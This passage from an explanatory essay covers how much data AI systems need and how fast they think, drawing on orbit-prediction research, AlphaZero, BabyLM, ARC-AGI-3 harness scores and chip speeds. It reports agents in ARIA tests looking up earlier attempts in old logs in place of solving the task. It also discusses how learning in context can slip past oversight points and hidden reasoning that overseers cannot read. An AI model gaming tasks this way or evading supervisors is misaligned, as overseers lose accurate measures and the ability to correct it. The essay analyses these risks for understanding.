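Some commenters looked for evidence in the light rather than the motion. Shadows show where the light comes from, and water drops on the apple bend it. One commenter suggested that a machine could compare the red, green and blue values, recognise the spectrum of a hot object such as the sun, and perhaps infer other physics from it. Titotal replied that three filtered totals per pixel are not a spectrum. The machine would have to discover which colours the filters let through, and the spectrum depends on temperature, which it would also have to discover. Another commenter noted that ordinary cameras seldom record the fine lines in a spectrum above the noise.

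A more ambitious argument is that the picture's existence is itself evidence. Somebody built the camera, so the laws of physics must allow for intelligent beings, and most possible laws probably don't. A world with only Newton's mechanics also could not support the chemistry of apples. Titotal anticipated this argument. Both pictures in his essay were generated by computer programs that contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's, and a simulated apple needs no chemistry. Commenters pointed out that the programmers still had to live in a universe that allowed for them. This is a fair reply for Solomonoff's ideal learner, but a real machine would have to work out which laws lead to beings who build cameras, and nobody has shown that this is feasible.

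### Predicting orbits without finding the law

Real systems can also miss the law of gravity even with far more data than three frames. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, 2025) trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

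The researchers then tested whether the network had learned Newton's law. They trained it further to predict the force on each planet, giving it 1% of the true forces in our solar system as examples, and it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test, they used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. The program found a different nonsensical formula for the network's predictions on each of five samples of simulated solar systems. In one formula, the force was a cosine of a cosine and did not depend on distance. When the researchers instead trained a model on the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

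Some of this failure may come from the data. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, for the same reason that heavy and light apples fall together, so the force on the planet is hard to infer from its orbit alone. This explanation is less convincing for our own solar system, where the network was given some of the true forces. The network was also small and trained only on orbital data, so the result is weak evidence about what larger systems can do. But it does show that a system can predict observations almost perfectly without having learned the law that produced them.

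The network's prior seems to matter a lot. Vafa and colleagues point out that another team recovered Newton's law of gravity from orbital data in 2023, using a network with Newton's laws of motion built in. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why the transformer failed and also points to inductive biases, the preferences among hypotheses that a learner brings to its data.

### Einstein and the orbit of Mercury

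Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares give a real case of learning from little data in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They are impressed that Einstein worked out relativity "from so little data". In 1919, astronomers photographed stars near the sun during an eclipse and found that their light bent as he had predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that careful thinkers did not need to wait for this result, because the theory already explained Mercury's orbit.

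The point of Mercury's orbit closest to the sun shifts by about 575 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). The gravity of the other planets explains about 532 of these. General relativity explains the remaining 43 without any constant that Einstein could have adjusted to fit them. Scientists gave him less credit for this because the measurements were older than the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares call the demand for new observations a crutch for people prone to hindsight bias and cheating.

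Bayes' rule supports them, since it does not depend on when an observation was made. Suppose a rival theory made every figure from 0 to 100 arcseconds equally likely, and astronomers had measured the figure to within one arcsecond either way. The observed range would have a probability of 2% under the rival theory and nearly 100% under general relativity. The measurement would multiply the odds on general relativity by about 50, or between five and six bits of evidence.

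The case supports the claim about three frames less well, because Einstein started with so much. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) describes what Einstein inherited. Maxwell's equations had unified electricity and magnetism, and the Michelson–Morley experiment had found no change in the speed of light as the Earth moved. The mathematician Marcel Grossmann introduced Einstein to the geometry of curved spaces. Einstein's starting point for general relativity was that acceleration mimics gravity, which is true only if all objects fall at the same rate. Newton had confirmed this with pendulums to one part in a thousand, and by Einstein's time Loránd Eötvös had confirmed it to one part in a billion, using an instrument much like Cavendish's. Even the 43 arcseconds came from many years of telescope observations, and astronomers could isolate them only by using Newton's theory to calculate how much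 the other planets contributed.

Einstein also took several wrong turns. In 1913 he and Grossmann came close to the right equations but rejected them, because they wrongly concluded that the equations did not reduce to Newton's law where gravity is weak. They published a different theory, which failed to explain Mercury's orbit. By the summer of 1915 that failure was one of several reasons Einstein had to doubt the theory. On 18 November he announced that his revised equations gave the right figure for Mercury, and a week later he presented the finished theory.

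The eclipse test had a similar history. Yudkowsky and Soares say the test came eight years after the theory, which is correct only if one counts from 1911, when Einstein first published a figure for the bending of starlight. That figure was half the one he reached in 1915. An accurate measurement would have contradicted the 1911 figure, but the outbreak of war stopped an expedition that went to Crimea in 1914 to measure the bending.

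Zahavy instead concludes from the shortage of data that large language models lack what it takes to make Einstein's leap. Newton's theory fitted nearly every observation, so a system that learned only by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost nothing to correct. He thinks a model could plausibly derive general relativity if somebody gave it Einstein's physical assumptions. His evidence is mostly historical. A more direct test would be to train a model only on what people knew at the time. According to the website Mentat, an independent researcher who tried this with a small model and about 22 billion words of old text got flashes of relativity mixed with nonsense. Because the model was small, this result is weak evidence about what a large one could do.

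Einstein's success is good evidence that a few extra facts can be enough for someone who already knows a great deal, but it gives little reason to think anyone could succeed without that knowledge.

### Starting from the human record

A real AI system would be closer to Einstein's position than to that of a machine with three frames. Developers train language models on a large share of what people have written, including the results of Cavendish, Eötvös and the eclipse expeditions. The people in Yudkowsky's story have a similar advantage, because they know the mathematics and physics of their own world before the first image arrives. Titotal concedes that no real AGI would be as constrained as the machine in his essay, but maintains that even the greatest intelligence could not make some deductions without the right observations and equipment.

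In practice, therefore, the limit applies to questions that existing measurements leave open. For example, some theories of physics imply that protons eventually decay, and others do not. Experiments have never detected a decay, which rules out the theories that predict the fastest decay but leaves many others. A system could read every physics paper and still be unable to tell which theory is right.

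Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the need for data may slow an AI down, but they expect this to matter less than people think. A better reasoner might notice that old observations already contain the answer, or combine many tests in one experiment and separate the results afterwards. It might also build a device that works under all of its ten best guesses, without finding out which is right. That last method fails if all ten guesses are wrong, or if no single design suits them all. Often, though, a system can achieve its goal without knowing which theory is true. For example, it needs to know how fast apples fall to catch one, but it doesn't need to know why they fall.

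When existing records don't settle a question that matters to its plans, an AI system has to act to find out, such as by ordering equipment, running a program or asking a person. People then have a chance to notice or refuse, although an experiment on software or in a conversation may look like ordinary work. The system may also find that somebody else has already done the experiment. ARIA (2026), a British government research agency, tests AI agents by having them work out the rules of hidden simulated worlds. In early runs, some agents that could see old logs or shared folders tried to look up previous attempts instead.

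## How much data machines and people need

An AI system that has to experiment must wait for results, so it can learn faster if it needs fewer of them. During training, machines usually need far more data than people do, but once trained, the best of them can now work out some unfamiliar tasks with less experience than a person needs.

### AlphaZero's games

AlphaZero began with the rules of a game and a neural network with random parameters. It played against itself, searching through possible continuations before each move. Training then adjusted the network to predict who would win and which moves the search would select. David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind reported in 2018 that AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours and 140 million games of Go in 13 days. In chess, it overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest programs at the time, after four hours. In Go, it took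 30 hours to overtake the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which fits Yudkowsky's "a day or so".

A professional who played ten games every day for forty years would play 146,000. AlphaZero played about 300 times as many games of chess in nine hours. If it played Go at a steady rate, it played about 13 million games in the first 30 hours, or about ninety times the professional's total.

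The comparison is a little unfair because AlphaZero became stronger than any professional and had no teachers, books or records of other people's games. But even if the professional had also studied 100,000 games by other players, AlphaZero's total in chess would still be nearly 180 times as large.

DeepMind fitted so many games into nine hours by using 5,000 specialised chips in parallel, which together finished around 1,400 games of chess a second. AlphaZero needed a lot of data, but it made up for this by gaining experience very fast.

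### Time to learn

The time a learner takes depends on both its sample efficiency and its supply of data:

time to learn = samples needed ÷ samples per unit of time.

A sample here is one unit of experience, such as a game or an experiment. AlphaZero needed nearly 20 million games to overtake Stockfish, and it played them in four hours. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 5,000 years to play that many.

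Now suppose that each sample is a laboratory experiment that takes a month. A learner that needed 20 million of them would wait more than 1.6 million years. A thousand laboratories working in parallel would still take over 1,600 years, even if no experiment depended on the result of an earlier one. A learner that needed ten experiments could run them one after another in a single laboratory in ten months. When samples take this long to collect, a learner saves much more time by needing fewer of them than by thinking faster between them.

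Developers can sometimes avoid the wait by simulating the experiment. This works perfectly for chess, because the rules fully define the game and a program can follow them exactly. Nobody has an equally accurate simulation of a living cell or an economy, and building one would take a lot of real data.

Yudkowsky relies on a similar contrast in item 11 of MIRI's list. He argues that it would cost too much to run a million training runs in which a system fails to build nanotechnology (molecular-scale machines). A system that could build it would therefore have to apply what it had learned in cheaper training to a task unlike anything in that training. This makes generalisation as important as the number of samples.

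### Atari from two hours of play

For years, programs that learned video games from scratch also needed far more play than people. In 2015, DeepMind's DQN learned Atari games from the screen and score alone, but it used about 38 days of play for each game. In 2021, Weirui Ye and colleagues cut this to about two hours with their program EfficientZero.

EfficientZero was compared with a professional games tester who had also practised each game for about two hours. On the scale used, 0% is the score of a player who presses buttons at random and 100% is the tester's. Over 26 games, EfficientZero averaged 194%. A few very high scores pulled up that average, but the median was still 109%, so it beat the tester in at least half the games.

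EfficientZero got more out of each frame by learning to predict what would happen after each possible action. It could then use those predictions to test plans without playing them out in the game. During training, it compared the predicted next state with the real one, so it could learn even from moments when it scored nothing. It also went back over old games as its estimates improved.

In 2023, Max Schwarzer and colleagues got human-level scores from the same two hours with a program called BBF, which used no search. In 2024, EfficientZero V2 extended the original EfficientZero method to simulated robots.

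This is much better evidence than AlphaZero that machines can learn from little data, since these networks started with random parameters while the human tester had a lifetime of experience. But Atari games are narrow, and a program can earn points by pressing a button at exactly the right moment, so its score partly measures speed and precision.

### Words heard and words read

Language models need much more data than children do. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, or some 27 trillion words. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by about age 13. On these figures, the models received at least 270,000 times as many words as a child.

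However, the model and the child learned different things. Qwen3 covers more than a hundred languages, along with law, chemistry and programming, a range no 13-year-old has mastered. To find out how much text a machine needs to learn language itself, researchers have to train it on about as many words as a child encounters and test it on what a child learns.

The BabyLM Challenge, a research contest that began in 2023, does roughly this. Its main track allows 100 million words of training text and a smaller track allows 10 million. Some tests use pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "the keys on the table are wet" and "the keys on the table is wet". The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

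In the first contest, the winning models outperformed models trained on trillions of words, according to the organisers. The winners used an improved network design, while most attempts to arrange the text from easy to hard did not help much. In 2024 the organisers found that scores rose with the amount of computation used, although everyone had the same limit on data. None of the entries that learned from both text and pictures beat the organisers' baseline models that year. For the 2025 contest, the organisers allowed at most ten passes through the text, partly because children don't hear all the same language repeated hundreds of times.

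BabyLM suggests that a machine can learn much of a language's grammar from about as many words as a child hears. It provides little evidence about the other things children can do with language at that age, such as following a conversation or explaining why a joke is funny.

### Scarce data and plentiful computing power

Large AI companies have had little reason to use data sparingly while more was available on the web. That is changing, because their computing power grows much faster than the supply of new text. The simplest response is to train on the same text repeatedly. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that repeating text up to four times was almost as good as using the same amount of new text, but further repetition soon became much less useful. A model trained on the same text too many times starts to memorise it.

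Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford University asked in 2025 how well a model could do with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computing power. They used 200 million tokens, not far above the amount of language a child encounters. To reduce memorisation, they pulled the model's parameters towards zero during training about 30 times more strongly than usual. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. Together with larger models and repeated passes over the text, these changes matched a standard method that had about five times as much data. A single smaller model trained to imitate the combined models kept most of the benefit.

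The same year, Mihir Prabhudesai and colleagues trained language models to fill in randomly hidden tokens, whereas most language models always predict the next token. The training algorithm hid a different selection of tokens on each pass, so the same sentence gave the model a new task each time. With scarce text and enough computing power, these models overtook next-token models.

A fivefold saving is substantial but small compared with a ratio of 270,000. Closing the gap would take between seven and eight improvements of that size, multiplied together. The real gap is smaller, because much of the text used to train large models covers things that children never learn. Still, these experiments show that models need so much data partly because of how developers train them when data are plentiful, and that developers can use computing power to reduce that need.

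### Learning without further training

In-context learning works differently. A language model predicts each token from all the text before it, so its predictions tend to follow any examples of a task in that text. Suppose a user invents three nouns and forms each plural by repeating the first syllable. If the user adds a fourth noun, a good model will usually form its plural the same way. But in a new conversation without the examples, the model has no access to the rule.

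In 2021, Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed an explanation for how a model can learn from a few examples. During training, the model reads many kinds of document and learns how each tends to continue. Given a few examples, it behaves as if it were inferring which kind of document it is reading. In Bayesian terms, the examples are evidence that updates a prior learned in training. A few examples can be enough because the model only has to choose among patterns it has already learned.

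In 2024, Google researchers gave Gemini 1.5 a grammar, a word list and about 400 translated sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that such models learned almost entirely from the translated sentences and got little from the explanations of grammar. Still, a few hundred examples were enough for a model already trained on an enormous amount of text in other languages.

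Translation benefits from what a model already knows about other languages. A harder test is to give the model a task as unlike its training as possible and measure how much experience it needs.

### Unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark, or standard test, that does this with simple computer games. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit founded by François Chollet and Mike Knoop, describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player has to find out what the keys do and how to win by acting, without any instructions. Each new level builds on what the player learned in earlier ones.

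The designers tried to rely only on knowledge that everybody has, such as that objects persist and collide, that things fall, and that some objects pursue goals. They left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also required that, apart from the easy opening levels, a player pressing keys at random should solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries.

ARC-AGI-3 waits for each move, so quick reactions don't help. Thinking longer carries no penalty either, because only actions that affect the game are counted. The benchmark therefore separates learning from speed much better than Atari does. In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation hoped that counting actions would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI systems learn.

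To set the human baseline, ten members of the public tried each game for the first time. The baseline for a level is about the median number of actions among those who completed it. The foundation originally used the second-best player's number. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, it changed this because a lucky early choice could have too much effect on such a tight standard.

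If the baseline for a level is h actions and the AI system uses a actions, its score for that level is

(h/a)².

A system that completes a level in the baseline number of actions scores 100%, one that takes twice as many scores 25%, and one that takes five times as many scores 4%. The foundation normally stops a system at five times the baseline, and an unfinished level scores nothing. It caps h/a, the baseline number of actions divided by the system's, at 1.15 so that a lucky shortcut can't distort the result. Later levels count for more, and in a five-level game the last counts five times as much as the first.

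The foundation reports that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people solved each one. A typical person scores much lower. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games, which are easier than those used for official scores.

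When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best AI score under the revised rules was 0.50%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A system that completes a level within the limit gets at least 4% for it, so an overall score this low means that the model left nearly all the levels unfinished, not just that it learned slowly. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that two slightly later models failed most often because they drew the wrong conclusion about how the game worked, even after correctly noticing the immediate effect of an action, for instance that a key rotated an object.

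By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%. If it finished every level equally efficiently, it took about 26% more actions than the human baseline. It could also have got this score by matching people on most levels and failing the rest. In a different software set-up, Astra scored 99.9%.

### Why one model got two scores

A harness is the software that connects a model to a task. It passes the model each picture of the game, sends the model's move back to the game and controls what the model can still see of its earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two harnesses used to get Astra's scores.

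The Standard harness is the same for every company's model. The model can write notes and carry them from one move to the next, but it has to select what to keep. The Provider Adapter harness adds features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the older part of the record when the record grows too long.

OpenAI had seen the effect of such features in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official set-up discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out much of the game again each time. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model wrote about a sixth as much. OpenAI benefits from a set-up that makes its models look good,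 but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra show the same pattern. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, well above its best result in the Standard harness.

The Standard scores are the better comparison between models. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large rise.

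The higher score also matters to the question of how little experience a machine can learn from. The model's parameters are the same in both harnesses, so the difference in score comes from what the system can remember. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also need many more moves. The system's sample efficiency therefore depends on both the model and its memory, and a developer can improve it without further training.

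With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and averaged about 52% fewer per level. Once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally needs about as many actions as people do, or fewer. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could solve the games.

Other companies soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results*, a list of scores from November 2026, shows 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. ARC Prize doesn't name the harness in the list, but the 99.95% listed for GPT-6 matches the Provider Adapter run. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, also from November, scored only 2.55%, even though it scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, an older test in which the system infers a rule from a few pairs of pictures.

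### What fewer actions leave out

An AI system can use fewer actions by thinking more before each one. The Provider Adapter run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. Human testers needed more actions, but ARC Prize paid them only roughly $13 for each game they attempted.

In another experiment, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. Like EfficientZero, it could then try plans on a model of the game before making a real move. The human testers had no such tools, so this experiment can only be used to compare people with Astra and its software together.

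A low action count also doesn't prove that the system understood the game as a person would, as *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) argues. Two players may make the same moves, one because she has worked out the rule and the other because he has recognised a similar game. A tester could tell them apart by changing one rule halfway through and seeing whether both adjust.

A system may score well on such a test because it recognises the type of puzzle from its training. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that a developer could train a system on large numbers of games that imitate the test and raise its score without making it better at anything else. The foundation thinks something like this happened with the two earlier versions of the test, whether or not anyone intended it. Google's Gemini 3 correctly matched the numbers in those puzzles to colours, although nobody had told it which number meant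 which colour.

The foundation made the private games different from the public ones to limit this, but it can't rule out that GPT-6 Astra practised on similar games during training. Nor can we tell from Astra's scores how much such practice helped. If it helped a lot, Astra would still be very sample-efficient in games of this kind, but we could infer less from its scores about how quickly it would learn a new kind of work.

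### Evolution and childhood as training data

All of these comparisons depend on when in a learner's history the counting starts. A person playing an unfamiliar game already has decades of experience. In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues measured how much this experience helps by redrawing a simple video game to hide clues such as the shapes of ladders and enemies. People needed about two minutes to finish the original game, but more than twenty when enough of these clues were removed, although the underlying game was the same.

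Some researchers also count evolution as part of human training. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has described the first stage of training a language model as a crude version of evolution. If hundreds of millions of years of animal life count as data, then people are not sample-efficient, and a model trained on trillions of words may compare well with them.

The main difficulty with this argument is the size of the human genome. It has about 3.1 billion letters, each one of four kinds, so it can hold at most 6.2 billion bits, or about 0.8 gigabytes. The largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and takes up about 810 gigabytes in its usual 16-bit form, roughly a thousand times as much. A newborn therefore can't inherit nearly as much detailed knowledge as a language model takes from its training text. Children also learn whichever language they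 grow up with, so the vocabulary and grammar of Japanese or Finnish must come from what they hear.

Even a small amount of information can make a great difference to learning, as a well-chosen prior does for Solomonoff's ideal learner. The genome builds a brain that learns well and may be predisposed to see the world as made of objects and other minds. The closest equivalent in AI is probably the network's design and training method, which researchers have improved over decades of trial and error. A comparison that adds evolution to the human total should also add that work to the machine's. Language models benefit from human evolution too, because their training text came from human brains.

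Any comparison of how much data children and language models need depends as much on which data are counted as on where each starts. A child learns from sights and sounds as well as words. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued that a four-year-old has received as much data through the eyes as the largest language models have received as text. Visual input of two megabytes a second over 16,000 waking hours comes to about 115 trillion bytes. At four bytes per token, Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens come to about 144 trillion bytes.

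The child's advantage nearly disappears if data is measured in bytes, but successive moments of vision are highly repetitive, so most of those bytes add little information. Children who are blind from birth also learn to speak fluently, which suggests that vision isn't what lets people learn language from so few words.

The right count therefore depends on the purpose. An estimate of how much data it takes to produce an intelligent system from nothing should include evolution for people and the history behind the machine. For comparing how a child and a model learn grammar, the number of words each receives is a better measure. A person supervising a finished system is interested more narrowly in how much new experience it needs to gain a new ability.

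### What this means for the people in charge

Learning after training matters more for human correction than learning during training, because training gives people points at which they can stop. To train a model, a company has to collect the data and start the run, and it can examine the result before releasing it. When the model needs a great deal of data, the company has more opportunities to notice what it is teaching, though none of this makes training safe.

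A system that learns in context can acquire an ability while it is in use, from a manual, an old log or a handful of attempts. Nobody has to approve a new training run, and the company's tests before release may not cover the new ability. If a supervisor plans to step in after ten failed attempts at something forbidden, that would stop a system that needs fifty attempts to succeed, but not one that needs five. The supervisor faces the same problem whether the ability to learn that quickly came from evolution, trillions of words of text or practice on similar tasks.

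ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence that some systems can already learn this quickly in small worlds with fixed rules. ARC Prize cautions that the games are less complex and open-ended than the real world. Outside the games, results may be noisy and an action's effects may take months to appear, so a system may need many more attempts and much more time to learn.

In one respect, in-context learning is easier to correct than training. If an operator clears the system's memory and restarts the original model, whatever the system learned on the job is gone, unless it saved that elsewhere. Reading that memory can be harder than erasing it. Under the Standard harness, Astra kept its lessons in notes that a person could read, though in its own dense shorthand. In the set-up where it learned with the fewest moves, part of what it carried forward was reasoning that ARC Prize could not see.

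## How fast AI systems think

We can't tell from Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 whether it thought faster than the human testers. The usual reason for expecting AI to think much faster than people is the speed of its hardware. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of this argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A neuron in the brain fires at most about 200 times a second, while the clock that paces a processor's operations ticks about two billion times a second, or ten million times as often.

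### Minds in fast motion

Bostrom uses the term speed superintelligence for a system that can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. His simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a program that copies a person's brain in enough detail to think as that person does. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to this part of his book, adds that electronic components can send signals to each other about two million times as fast as neurons can.

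In *On the potential of superfast minds*, Milan repeats Bostrom's example of an emulation that runs 10,000 times as fast as a person. It could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. These figures are about right; for example, eight hours multiplied by a million is 913 years. Bostrom also imagines the emulation, at 10,000 times human speed, watching a friend's teacup fall for several hours. This is an exaggeration, because a cup takes 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, which the emulation would experience as about 75 minutes.

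Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, explains the dangers of AI to newcomers by showing them a slow-motion film of people on a railway platform, who hardly seem to move. Then he asks them to imagine AI systems that decide and act ten million times as fast as people. For these systems, one second would be like nearly four months, and people would seem as still as plants or rocks.

Critch thought the film slowed people down by a factor of around 100. One viewer calculated 26, because the photographer shot 1,300 frames a second and the film plays at 50. Critch tried his argument on about 30 people and showed the film to half of them. That half seemed to spend much longer thinking up dangers for themselves. This suggests that the film prompts people to think about the dangers, but it isn't evidence that a real system will run even 26 times as fast as a person, let alone ten million times.

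### From clock ticks to tokens

In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (January 2024), Ege Erdil argues against inferring an AI's thinking speed from its processor's clock rate. Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), and most of the work consists of matrix multiplications, which combine large tables of numbers. A GPU's clock ticks about once a nanosecond, but useful operations take much longer. On Nvidia's A100, fetching a number from the nearest memory takes about 30 ticks, and fetching one from the next nearest takes 200 to 350. Because of these and other delays, even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks. One that uses the chip efficiently takes at least 100 microseconds.

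A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, and each layer needs the result of the one before. Erdil takes a model with 100 layers and two multiplications per layer that have to happen in order. The time for one token is then

100 layers × 2 multiplications × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds,

so the model can produce at most 50 tokens a second in any one text. In 20 milliseconds, the A100's clock ticks about 28 million times. A neuron firing at 200 Hz fires four times. The processor's lead of ten million has gone into producing a single token.

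Erdil describes 50 tokens a second as not too far from human reading speed. In 2019, the psychologist Marc Brysbaert estimated from 190 studies that adults silently read English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute. At three quarters of a word per token, the conversion is

multiple of reading speed = tokens per second × 0.75 × 60 / 238.

This makes 50 tokens a second about nine times as fast as a person reads. That gap is larger than Erdil's description suggests but far smaller than a factor of ten million.

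His limit also depends on using the chip efficiently. If each multiplication took only the minimum of 4.5 microseconds, 200 of them would take 0.9 milliseconds, and the model could produce about 1,100 tokens a second. But most of the chip's capacity would be idle, and a large model would need many chips, which would spend extra time exchanging results. The limit of 50 tokens a second is therefore mainly a limit on what a company can offer cheaply, and a company willing to pay more can exceed it.

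### Giving every parameter its own circuit

An engineer who works on AI chips replied to Erdil that dedicated hardware could run models much faster than GPUs do. A GPU has far fewer multiplying circuits than a large model has parameters, so it has to reuse them. The engineer imagined giving every parameter its own circuit, so that a whole layer could finish in about ten clock ticks. The engineer estimated that a model with 175 billion parameters would then need about 310,000 times as many circuits as an H100, a more recent Nvidia GPU. The model could run roughly a million times as fast as the brain, assuming the brain has an effective clock rate of one or two thousand ticks a second.

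In the same discussion, another participant objected that a machine with a quadrillion such circuits would cover about two square kilometres. Light can cross a kilometre only 300,000 times a second, so a clock keeping the whole machine in step could tick at most 300 times as fast as the brain's. The engineer answered that nobody would build it as a single chip with one clock, and that thousands of chips could each work on part of a layer and pass on the results through optical links.

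Distance would still limit the speed of such a machine. If each of 200 steps had to send its result a kilometre at the speed of light, the signals would take two thirds of a millisecond per token, which caps the machine at 1,500 tokens a second. Placing successive layers side by side would raise that cap greatly, because a signal would then cross the whole machine only about once per token.

The engineer didn't expect anyone to build this, because companies earn more from slower hardware that many customers share. But a small version now exists. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* describes the HC1, a chip from the Canadian company Taalas that permanently contains one language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which dates from 2024 and has eight billion parameters. Taalas claims almost 17,000 tokens a second for each user. In August 2024, the programmer Simon Willison recorded 1,800 tokens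 a second for the same model on hardware from Cerebras, another chipmaker. Willison (2026) also notes that Taalas stores each parameter in only three or six bits, which saves space but can make a model less accurate.

The HC1 can run only the model it was built for. Network World's *AMD to buy Taalas, maker of model-specific AI chips for enterprise inference* quotes analysts who expect this to limit the chip to steady, high-volume work such as fraud detection. Taalas can adapt its design to a new model by changing two metal layers, but only before a chip leaves the factory.

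According to Wccftech, Taalas also claims 12,000 tokens a second for DeepSeek's R1, a much larger model, on 30 chips. R1 has 671 billion parameters, so it would need 84 chips at the HC1's eight billion per chip. Taalas therefore seems to be assuming a denser chip.

### Token rates in 2026

Other companies have made programmable chips faster by reducing the distance data travels between memory and processor. A GPU keeps a large model's parameters in separate memory and has to fetch them repeatedly as it generates text. Cerebras makes each chip from a whole silicon wafer, with 44 gigabytes of memory on the chip. Er (2026) explains in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* that the parameters stay in place while the tokens move through layers spread over several wafers.

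OpenAI began offering GPT-5.6 Sol on these chips to a small group of customers in August 2026. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) reports speeds of up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times as fast as the standard service. If both maximums apply to the same case, the standard service produces about 54 tokens a second, close to what Erdil calculated for GPUs.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, independently measured a similar speed for another very large model, Kimi K2.6. The Chinese model, which has a trillion parameters, produced 981 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Cerebras запустила трильйонну AI-модель Kimi K2.6 із частотою 1000 токенів на секунду*.

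Smaller models run faster still. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes an Nvidia rack of 256 chips that also keep parameters in their own memory. Artificial Analysis measured 3,431 tokens a second on it for Google's Gemma 4 31B, which has 31 billion parameters. The test sent 50 requests one at a time, so each request had the whole rack to itself. The fastest public service for the same model managed 870 tokens a second, but it shared its hardware among customers. Nvidia showed 10,996 tokens a second on stage, but no outsider has verified that figure.

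| System | Parameters | Tokens per second | Multiple of silent reading | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil's example on GPUs | not specified | 50 | 9 | calculation |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast mode | undisclosed | up to 750 | 140 | company figure |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras | 1 trillion | 981 | 190 | independent test |
| Gemma 4 31B on Nvidia's rack | 31 billion | 3,431 | 650 | independent test, one user |
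| Llama 3.1 8B on the HC1 | 8 billion | about 17,000 | 3,200 | company figure |

Some methods also produce several tokens in each pass through the layers, which Erdil's calculation doesn't account for. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model can check them together because it already has the predicted tokens that come before each one. It keeps the predictions before the first one it rejects, so if it gains four tokens per pass on average, it needs a quarter as many passes.

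Text diffusion models start with a row of blanks and fill in many of them in each pass. Willison tried one from Google, DiffusionGemma, and received 2,409 tokens in 4.4 seconds.

Ten thousand times reading speed would be about 53,000 tokens a second, roughly three times the rate Taalas claims for its small model. Ten million times reading speed would be 53 million tokens a second, or 19 nanoseconds per token. A model with 200 steps in sequence would have to finish each step in a fifth of a tick of Bostrom's 2 GHz clock. Even if every pass produced ten tokens, each step would have only two ticks, compared with the ten the engineer allowed for dedicated circuits. A model built like today's therefore couldn't reach Critch's ratio at that clock rate.

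### A token is not a thought

The reading multiples compare a language model's writing speed with a person's reading speed. A fast typist manages perhaps one word a second, so GPT-5.6 Sol at full speed writes about 560 times as fast as a person types and 140 times as fast as a person reads. Neither figure measures the speed of thought, since a chess player can choose a move without putting anything into words and a judge may think for a week about one sentence. Bostrom's figure of 10,000 would apply to everything in an emulated mind, so a system that writes 10,000 times as fast as people read wouldn't necessarily match it.

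Comparing arithmetic gives a very different result. Erdil uses an estimate that the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second. A language model needs about two operations per parameter for each token, so the HC1 at 17,000 tokens a second does

2 × 8 billion × 17,000 ≈ 2.7 × 10^14

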